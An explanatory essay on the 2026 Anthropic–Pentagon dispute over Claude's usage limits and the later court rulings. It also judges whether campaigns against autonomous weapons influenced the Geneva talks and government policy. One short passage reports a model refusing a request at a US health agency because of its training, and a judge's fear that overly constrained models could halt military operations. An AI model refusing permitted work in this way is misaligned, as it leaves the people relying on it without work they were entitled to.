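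In February 2025 Google deleted the list of uses it had promised not to pursue, including weapons. Hassabis and another Google executive, James Manyika, wrote in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on national security. Dropping the general promise on weapons did not break the narrower pledge that Hassabis had signed. The general promise had lasted less than seven years, and the employees who won it could not enforce it. By then protest had also become riskier for staff. In April 2024 Google dismissed 28 employees after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

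### The two limits Anthropic kept

Anthropic does not oppose military AI. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Under the terms of use, the military could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

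In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two limits. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, but supported lawful spying on foreigners. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly on the grounds that today's models are not reliable enough and proper safeguards do not exist yet. He called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy, and wrote that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". Anthropic had offered to help the department make them more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

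Once its models improve, Anthropic could therefore drop this limit without contradicting anything it has said, but Stop Killer Robots would object to machines that target people even if those machines never made a mistake. Platformer notes that Anthropic had recently taken part in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone swarms.

The limits existed only in the contract. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see what the military types into Claude and cannot alter a model or shut it down after delivery. If an officer had broken the terms, the company would have had no technical way to stop the violation and might never have found out.

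### The demand for all lawful uses

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the US Department of War discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services.

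The department had practical reasons as well as a principle. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official said that it was often unclear which uses the limits covered, and that officials could not negotiate each use with a supplier or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, later told the court that Anthropic had offered to make exceptions if the department called the company in real time. A commander would understandably not want to make such a call during an attack.

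The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, also said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's two limits would have done little to restrict the department, and the dispute was mostly about who should set them.

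Amodei answered that the law has gaps. The US government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can now combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Requiring uses to be "lawful" does not rule out autonomous weapons either, because the Pentagon's directive does not prohibit them.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, according to an account the court treated as undisputed. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. On 26 February he publicly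 refused and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

### The designation

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump posted that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for routine office work such as writing invoices.

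Congress wrote the supply chain law in 2010 to keep hostile outsiders from sabotaging sensitive military computer systems. The secretary can use it to exclude a supplier from those systems, but only after finding in writing that no less intrusive measure would work. Amodei said the government had never before labeled an American company a supply chain risk.

Michael justified the designation in a four-page memorandum dated three days after Trump's and Hegseth's posts. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that it had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology during active operations. This complaint referred to a comment by one unnamed executive to a contractor, and Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use. On 4 March,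 after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Human Rights Watch reports that the company accepted "any lawful use". OpenAI said it had kept safeguards against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it published some of the wording. Under that wording, its models were not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy required human control.

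This wording adds little to what the department already had to do, and the department can change its own policy. According to Human Rights Watch, Hegseth's January memo appears to have dropped the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. If so, the memo had already weakened one of the rules OpenAI was relying on when it signed.

In a staff memo that leaked in March, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". He later apologised for the memo's tone. He was writing about a competitor that had just taken his customer, so his percentages deserve little weight. OpenAI soon reportedly resumed talks with the Pentagon to add more safeguards, after its first attempt to reassure the public had failed.

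### Two courts, two results

Anthropic sued twice on 9 March because Hegseth had used two supply chain laws, and challenges to them go to different courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco heard one case, along with the challenge to Trump's and Hegseth's orders. Three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington heard the other.

| Date in 2026 | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Lin temporarily blocks the government's measures | |
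| 8 April | | The judges refuse to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims | |
| 25 September | | The judges uphold the designation, 2–1 |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's freedom of speech by punishing the company for criticising it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, and instead cited a lack of "trust". Lin thought the government's behaviour did not fit a real fear of sabotage. Officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic, and from April they were discussing how to use its new model, Mythos, for cybersecurity.

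The Washington judges deferred much more to the government. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, in April they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war. In September the majority called the designation reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail, Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

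That seems to conflict with Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot shut down a delivered model. But a model can also refuse a request because of its training, without anyone intervening. Claude had done this in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. The military had a special version that it could test before using, so the risk was probably smaller there, though it was not absurd to worry about it.

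Lin's ruling blocked Trump's ban across the government and Hegseth's order to contractors, while the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic out of military contracts. As of 20 November, the full appeals court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to do so because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the September decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

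Even a complete victory in court would not restore the two limits, because the Pentagon could still choose other suppliers, a right nobody disputes. In September its officials planned to move all classified AI work off Anthropic by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC learned in early October that the department had stopped using the company's tools (Prensa Libre, 2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*). The department had missed its original target of the end of August because Claude was built into so many systems, and had meanwhile expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*).

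### How staff and customers responded

In March, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* also lists supporting briefs from 149 former judges, a group of Catholic theologians, and technology trade associations. Many of those who filed were defending free speech or a company's right to turn down a contract, so their support for Anthropic does not necessarily mean they oppose autonomous weapons.

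On 27 April 2026, more than 560 Google employees signed an open letter urging their chief executive to refuse to let the US government use Google's AI in classified military operations, according to Amnesty International. They made up roughly one in three hundred employees, compared with one in twenty for the 2018 Maven letter, which about 4,000 signed. The comparison may understate support for the later letter, because the Maven letter had been open for weeks. The Pentagon's work with Google grew despite the Maven letter, and Google has seen from what happened to Anthropic that it now has much more to lose by refusing.

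The public response centred on QuitGPT, a campaign to get people to cancel ChatGPT. Posts about quitting attracted tens of thousands of upvotes on Reddit, though upvotes do not show how many people cancelled. About three dozen people came to a hastily arranged QuitGPT protest at OpenAI's headquarters on 3 March, two years after PauseAI had protested there about the company's first work for the Pentagon. They chanted against a "robot war" and urged employees to quit their jobs. Platformer reported that their other concerns included data centres' water use, taxing billionaires and human extinction, and doubted that they formed a coalition.

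A boycott has to be very large to matter financially to a company of OpenAI's size. Its revenue was running at $25 billion a year at the end of February. If 100,000 people cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would lose $24 million a year, about a thousandth of its revenue. The embarrassment probably mattered more than the money, because OpenAI went back to ask for more safeguards while this backlash was under way.

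The companies whose products the protesters used instead also did military work. Several protesters were already loyal users of Claude, which US forces were then using in the war on Iran. One had switched to Gemini, whose maker, Google, also had a Pentagon contract. Customers who want to punish a company for accepting worse terms than its rival can reasonably switch to the rival, but those who oppose AI in war would have to find a supplier that does no military work.

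### What the campaign groups said

Human Rights Watch criticised the Pentagon more than the companies. It called the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's limits "dangerous" and asked governments to respond by strengthening the draft rules on autonomous weapons under discussion in Geneva.

On 27 February, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute praised companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, for insisting on human control over killing. He also warned that people's safety and rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy". OpenAI announced its contract that night, which seemed to support his warning.

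Amnesty International and the other signatories of a joint statement in June went much further than Anthropic had. They quoted Anthropic's admission that its models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons, but also named Claude among the systems supporting attacks on Iran. They did not accept that guardrails in a model or human approval of each strike could currently make AI targeting acceptable. They asked companies to refuse or end contracts with armed forces that may be violating international law, and asked states to stop using AI in targeting. Amnesty had written to OpenAI and Anthropic about their human rights policies, but only OpenAI replied before the statement appeared.

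Anthropic's two limits would not have satisfied this demand. An army could respect both and still use Claude to suggest thousands of targets a week, as long as a person approved each one. Most of the campaigns were careful to defend Anthropic's right to refuse without endorsing the limits it chose.

### Should a company set the limits?

Tegmark objects that a company can change its policy whenever it likes, as Google did in 2025. A company may also make exceptions that the public never sees. Amnesty cites reports that Google and Amazon suspended their ordinary terms of service in contracts with the Israeli government. And a limit applies only to the company that adopts it, so the customer can turn to another company.

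Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military, which answers to an elected president. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a milder version of this argument that week. He said that "the government is supposed to be more powerful than private companies", and that it would be bad for society if companies abandoned the democratic process because they disliked whoever was in charge.

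Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the point more carefully for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He writes that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but the military cannot plan around an essential supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. This is a fair worry about a company that accepts a contract and later adds conditions. It applies less to Anthropic, because its military terms had contained the two limits from the start and the department had agreed to them.

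A company's refusal amounts to a veto only if the customer cannot easily replace it. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers. If so, Anthropic had no veto and the government could have dropped the contract, but Anthropic's refusal also could not keep AI out of autonomous weapons. A company whose model nobody could replace would have real power over military policy. That should make even people who dislike Hegseth's politics uncomfortable, since the company's next chief executive might want the opposite of what they want.

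Campaigners therefore can't expect much direct effect from persuading one company. They would need most of the leading ones to refuse together, and the designation has made that harder. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business. Its stock market flotation in November was still the largest on record, according to the Associated Press, but a smaller company might not survive the same treatment.

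### Did it change anything in Geneva or Washington?

The CCW's expert group met in Geneva the week after Trump's post, so Human Rights Watch addressed its appeal to the governments there. There is little sign that the dispute affected the talks. The main draft dated from December, before the dispute became public, and the version that governments adopted in September was weaker in several respects. The American delegates also worked for the administration that had just punished Anthropic for insisting on limits. More governments said during 2026 that they were ready to negotiate, but Stop Killer Robots had been lobbying them since before the dispute began.

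The episode may also have helped campaigners in a smaller way. Governments that favour these weapons often argue that the weapons will be more accurate than soldiers. Campaigners can now quote a leading AI company and Pentagon supplier saying that its models are not good enough. The quotation may not stay useful for long, because it is about the models of early 2026.

The dispute had a clearer effect in Washington. In March 2026 Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator, introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation and from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. These restrictions are close to Anthropic's two limits. The bill would also prohibit the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons, a ban that Senator Edward Markey and several members of the House had proposed in 2023. The defence budget law passed in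 December 2024 had already made it US policy that AI should not compromise human control over nuclear launches.

Slotkin could introduce her bill alone, but her party was in the minority in both houses, and Trump could veto it. In August and September, the judges in both of Anthropic's cases were still applying procurement law and the Constitution, neither of which specifies how much control a person must have over a weapon.

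Still, a law like Slotkin's would answer both objections to company limits. Elected representatives would set the rule, and a company could not quietly delete it. The law would also limit Pentagon contracts that allow "all lawful uses", whichever company supplied the model, because the uses Congress had prohibited would no longer be lawful.

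## Judging whether campaigns changed what governments did

Stop Killer Robots began in April 2013, and seven months later the CCW's parties agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. This timing suggests that the campaign had some effect but doesn't prove it, because governments often do what a campaign wants for their own reasons. Anyone deciding whether to fund a campaign, or how seriously to take one, has to judge whether it influenced governments' decisions or only coincided with them.

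### A test of influence

Michele Betsill and Elisabeth Corell faced the same problem with environmental negotiations. In *NGO Diplomacy* (2008) they recommend tracing how campaigners' ideas reached the final text, and asking what governments would have done without them. For military AI, that can be put as four steps:

1. Name the outcome, with a date and a responsible government or body, before looking at the evidence.
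2. Find out who proposed it first.
3. List the other things that could have caused it, such as a war, an election or a new weapon.
4. Compare it with a similar issue on which few people campaigned.

Evaluators need to name the outcome first because campaigners adjust their goals as they go. At the expert group's last session, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or a stronger one, and warned that anything less "would undo the progress" of 12 years. States then cut the draft, and three days later Human Rights Watch called the result a sufficient foundation for negotiations. That was reasonable lobbying, but an evaluator would record a failure if judging by the first statement and a success if judging by the second.

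Factors outside a campaign can also explain its failure. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the expert group's chair already expected that March that states would miss the UN secretary-general's 2026 deadline for a treaty, amid geopolitical tensions and European withdrawals from the landmine treaty. States might have missed the deadline even if the campaign had been better.

A government can respond to a campaign by agreeing to discuss a subject, adopting the campaign's language, changing its stated position, or changing what its armed forces buy and do. *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink's study of international campaigns, makes a similar division. Discussing a weapon can be much easier for a government than giving it up, so a campaign can do well in diplomatic meetings without affecting any army.

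### The agenda

Campaigners' best evidence of influence is the sequence of events that led to the first talks. A small group of academics, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, had called for limits on armed robots since 2009, with little response. Human Rights Watch took up the issue in November 2012 with its report *Losing Humanity*. The coalition formed in spring 2013, and the CCW's French chair proposed the first talks that November.

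Factors other than the campaigns may also have led governments to discuss autonomous weapons. The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomy in weapons two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared, so officials must have been drafting it well before then. American drone strikes had also made remote killing controversial. Governments would probably have had some discussion of the issue without the campaigns.

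Decision-support systems offer a comparison with autonomous weapons. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, but no coalition of similar size formed around targeting software, and the General Assembly did not take up military AI beyond autonomous weapons until late 2024. The Netherlands and South Korea then got it onto the agenda without a large campaign behind them. Governments can therefore start discussing a subject without a campaign, but campaigning does seem to make them start sooner. The CCW took up autonomous weapons when hardly any army admitted wanting them, whereas armies had already used targeting software in war by the time it reached the Assembly.

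### The history of "meaningful human control"

In Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), published that April, the British group proposed that international law should require "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. It listed three minimum requirements:

- **Information:** the operator and planners know enough about the area, the weapon's likely effects and why any object has been suggested as a target.
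- **Action:** a person has to do something to start the attack.
- **Accountability:** those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the result.

The British government had spoken of human control before the group did. On 26 March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor, told the House of Lords that weapons "will always be under human control". Article 36 welcomed the pledge but contrasted it with a 2011 Ministry of Defence paper, which described letting a drone fire on the basis of its own sensors as "only a small technical step" that might be legal. Because somebody always sets some limits on a weapon's mission, a ministry could call almost any arrangement human control. Article 36 added "meaningful" to exclude that reading.

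So the government was already using the noun when campaigners added the adjective. But campaigners may have influenced the minister's pledge too, since Article 36 had called for a ban a year earlier and members of Parliament had been questioning ministers about it.

Article 36 then took its phrase to Geneva, telling diplomats in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) that the key question was what "constitutes meaningful human control over individual attacks". Many of them adopted it, partly because governments that rejected a ban could still accept the phrase. But they often left out "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that people could then take the phrase to mean control over a weapon, its critical functions or each attack.

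The group tried to make the idea more precise in *Key elements of meaningful human control* (Moyes, 2016), which asked for predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human judgement with a chance to intervene; and accountability. Meanwhile, governments wrote their own versions of the idea.

| Date | Text | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | British minister | "under human control" |
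| April 2013 | Article 36 | "meaningful human control" over individual attacks |
| 2019 | CCW guiding principles | "human-machine interaction" |
| December 2025 | Expert group's draft | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" |
| August 2026 | Expert group's draft | "human judgement and control" |
| September 2026 | Expert group's report | "control and human judgment" |

Much of the replacement wording can be traced to government policy. The Pentagon's 2012 directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the United States preferred "judgment" to "control" in Geneva from the start. Britain's 2022 policy on military AI used the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement". By 2025 the draft phrase came at least as much from these two governments as from Article 36. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025)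 records that delegates still disagreed about its meaning. Stop Killer Robots was still asking for "meaningful human control" in March 2026.

Delegates gave substantive reasons for the change of word order in the last week, according to a machine transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Israel's delegate said that "human judgment and control", read as one idea, suggests that a person keeps controlling the weapon while it operates. In Israel's view, a person may exercise judgement through the weapon's design, the mission plan or the decision to activate it. Britain's delegate argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army may need. That morning, Portugal had said that control must be inherently human.

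One proposal would have required people to keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore's delegate said this was impossible for air defence, where missiles arrive within seconds. The ICRC partly agreed, saying that the law does not necessarily require direct human control of the weapon itself but does require humans to control its effects in a specific attack. That is fairly close to what Article 36 had asked for in 2013, before others dropped the phrase "over individual attacks".

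The practical measures were weakened more than the phrase was. ICRC (2026) describes an August draft that required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. On the last day, American and Russian diplomats reportedly removed the requirements of predictability and reliability, along with human review of targets that AI had identified. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, relays this account from The Washington Post. Each country had about ten lawyers working on the text in a closed meeting, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

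Xinhua has an obvious interest in a story that embarrasses Washington, but the Post cited documents as well as three unnamed people. If the account is right, states removed two of the properties on Moyes's list, along with a safeguard much like Article 36's original demand that people know why an object has been suggested as a target.

The US-drafted Political Declaration of 2023, a less contested text, gives some idea of what governments write when campaigners have less say. It asks for "appropriate care" and does not require human control of weapons. The expert group's report does require human control, even if states disagree about what it involves. Article 36 and its partners probably deserve much of the credit for that difference, though the governments that wanted a treaty had to defend the wording.

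### Stated positions

A government's change of position is evidence of influence only if nothing else explains it. Campaigning may have influenced Belgium, whose parliament asked the government in July 2018 to support a ban after Belgian scientists and campaigners had pressed for one. Belgium later joined the states seeking a negotiating mandate. But it had also supported earlier weapons bans, so it may have needed little persuasion.

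Shifts away from a campaign's position are easier to explain. The United States turned against the Assembly's resolutions in 2025 after a change of president, while the campaign was asking for much the same thing as before.

Britain's position has changed less than its wording. In 2013 it promised human control and saw no need for a treaty. In 2026 it still stressed human judgement, supported the weaker wording and resisted binding rules. Thirteen years of lobbying by a London-based group seem to have had little effect on its position on binding rules.

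### Spending and use in war

Armed forces are buying more autonomous systems. The Pentagon's budget request for 2026 was the first to list these systems separately, at $13.4 billion. For 2027 it requested about $54 billion for a single organisation, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had received about $226 million the year before. These are requests, and Congress decides how much the Pentagon may spend. They also cover boats, transport, software and drones that people supervise, so they are not a measure of spending on killer robots. Still, the Pentagon would be unlikely to plan this way if it expected a ban soon.

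Governments may deploy military AI slowly because of practical problems rather than restraint. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but by the deadline it had reportedly delivered only hundreds. Problems with production, cost and software explain the shortfall better than campaigning does.

President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, but no new version had appeared by late September, according to the Post's account as relayed by 谭. The current directive, from 2023, contains several provisions like those that diplomats deleted in Geneva. If the new version kept those provisions, campaigners could not claim much credit, because the requirement for human judgement predates their coalition. If it dropped them, that would be strong evidence that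 campaigners had failed to influence the military with the largest budget.

The evidence from battlefields is thin. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, against retreating soldiers the year before. The panel described the drone as an autonomous weapon that needed no data link to its operator, but did not establish that it had chosen its own targets in any given attack or killed anyone. The wreckage from Zaporizhzhia is better physical evidence but has much the same limitation. Panama's delegate told the expert group that "we do know that these weapons are being used", and no treaty or political norm had prevented that.

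The Turkish manufacturer of the Kargu-2 denied that the weapon could attack without an operator's command. It would have had less reason to do so if it expected customers to admire full autonomy. The denial is therefore a small sign of the stigma campaigners hope to create, although it might also reflect legal advice.

Everyday military practice may matter more than the campaign or the talks. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts studied 28 air defence systems for *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) and found that automation had gradually reduced what operators do and understand. In 2003, American Patriot batteries in Iraq had operators supervising them but still mistakenly shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Bode and Watts argue that armies had set a low standard for human control by accepting such systems for decades before diplomats discussed it.

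### What polls measure

Human Rights Watch has argued that autonomous weapons violate the Martens Clause, a provision of the laws of war that appeals to "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty applies. This argument gives campaigners a legal as well as a political reason to cite polls.

| Survey | Respondents | Opposed | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charli Carpenter, 2013 | 1,000 Americans | 55% | 26% |
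| Ipsos, 2017 | 23 countries | 56% | 24% |
| Ipsos, 2018 | 26 countries | 61% | 22% |
| Ipsos, 2020 | 28 countries | 61% | 21% |

Ipsos questioned nearly 19,000 people online for the 2018 survey, which the campaign commissioned. It told them that the weapons could select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike the drones of the time, and asked how they felt about using such weapons in war. The wording is fairly neutral, but online panels in poorer countries over-represent educated city dwellers, and the rise from 56% to 61% is partly due to a change in which countries took part. Even the 2020 survey predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the release of ChatGPT, so none of these figures is a reliable measure of current opinion.

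The political scientist Michael Horowitz suspected that people were judging autonomous weapons without any context. For *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), he ran two experiments in which randomly chosen groups of Americans received different information before giving their opinion. Those who learned that other countries or armed groups were developing the weapons became significantly more willing for the United States to develop them too. People also became much more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. Horowitz later ran the Pentagon office that revised the directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, but the random assignment makes it hard to dismiss his results for that reason.

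Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka tested the campaigns' arguments in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024). Americans' attitudes depended heavily on whether they believed autonomous weapons made more mistakes than human-operated ones. The researchers found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity increased opposition. This is awkward for Stop Killer Robots, which relies heavily on the dignity argument. The public may agree with the coalition because it worries about mistakes, and better technology could remove that worry.

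A poll can show that a majority dislikes an idea when an interviewer describes it, but not how much people care, whether they would change their vote, or whether a government will listen. In the 2018 survey, opposition was highest in Turkey, at 78%, and reached 74% in South Korea, yet both governments were resisting binding rules in 2026. A majority of Russians and a bare majority of Americans were also opposed.

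Aiming to show influence, campaigners would need more evidence than the percentage of people who agree with them. They could survey the same people before and after a campaign, include a region where nobody campaigned, and then check whether legislators from the two regions voted differently. None of the surveys in the table was designed this way.

### Why some weapons attract campaigns

Charli Carpenter, the political scientist behind the 2013 survey, studies why activists take up some problems and ignore others that seem as serious. For *"Lost" Causes* (2014) she held focus groups with staff of humanitarian and human rights organisations, and followed several attempts to start campaigns. She found that a few central organisations act as gatekeepers. Smaller groups and donors tend to follow them, so an issue the gatekeepers decline may fail to win support, however strong the case for it.

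Autonomous weapons fit this account. The academics who warned about them in 2009 had expertise but no network, and many established organisations thought the subject sounded too much like science fiction. A global campaign formed after Human Rights Watch took up the issue, although the weapons had hardly changed since 2009.

Carpenter's findings also complicate the comparison step of the test. Gatekeepers consider whether a campaign can win before they join it. If they mostly choose winnable issues, weapons with campaigns against them will face more restrictions than other weapons, even if campaigning itself achieves little. A fair comparison would need an issue that the gatekeepers nearly adopted.

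Critics say that campaigners' focus on killer robots drew attention away from other military AI. Anna Nadibaidze, Ingvild Bode and Qiaochu Zhang, in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024), point out that targeting software received far less attention than autonomous weapons, although armies were already using it. The Asser Institute's 2025 submission made the same complaint. The timing supports them, since the expert group was discussing systems that would need no human approval during the years when targeting software such as Maven and Lavender came into use.

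It is harder to show that the campaign caused the neglect. Targeting software is secret and hard to picture, and a person is formally in charge of it, so gatekeepers might have rejected it as a campaign issue even if nobody had thought of killer robots. Attention to autonomous weapons may even have helped by giving diplomats a vocabulary for machine targeting.

Article 36's original standard would also have covered much of this software. It applied to individual attacks and required people to know why an object had been suggested as a target, which an officer approving a computer-generated list may not know. That coverage was lost when governments applied the idea of human control to autonomous weapons instead of attacks. Campaigners who now want rules for decision-support software could return to the 2013 wording.

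### Signs that a campaign is failing

**A campaign can win more votes without creating new obligations.** Campaigners against depleted uranium, a dense metal used in armour-piercing shells, won their first General Assembly resolution in 2007 by 136 votes to 5. By 2014 a similar resolution had 150 votes. No treaty followed, and in 2023 Britain and the United States both sent depleted uranium shells to Ukraine. The resolutions on autonomous weapons have also won large majorities without obliging anyone to give up a weapon. Readers can judge progress by checking whether each new text requires something the previous one did not, such as a date for negotiations.

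**Governments interpret the wording they agree on differently.** The expert group's definition covers weapons and components "operating together", while earlier drafts called them functionally integrated. The chair said the meaning was the same. Aurel Sari, on EJIL: Talk!, doubts this because a loose network of sensors might now count as part of a weapon and need a legal review. The same problem affects "control and human judgment", which Turkey accepted on the understanding that it created no new legal standard.

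Campaigners can test an agreed phrase by asking several governments how it applies to the same weapon. Suppose an officer sends a drone to spend an hour searching a valley for tanks and cannot recall it. If one government thinks the officer's planning was enough control and another thinks the drone is out of control, the phrase will not restrain either of them.

**The rules cover only weapons that nobody wants.** Every army can agree to ban a weapon that strikes at random, because such a weapon is of little use. An evaluator should therefore ask whether a proposed rule would make any army withdraw or redesign a weapon it has in service or on order. If not, the rule may still be worth having as a precaution, like the ban on blinding lasers, but it has not changed what any army does. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people might well force such a change now, but states left it out of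 the September report.
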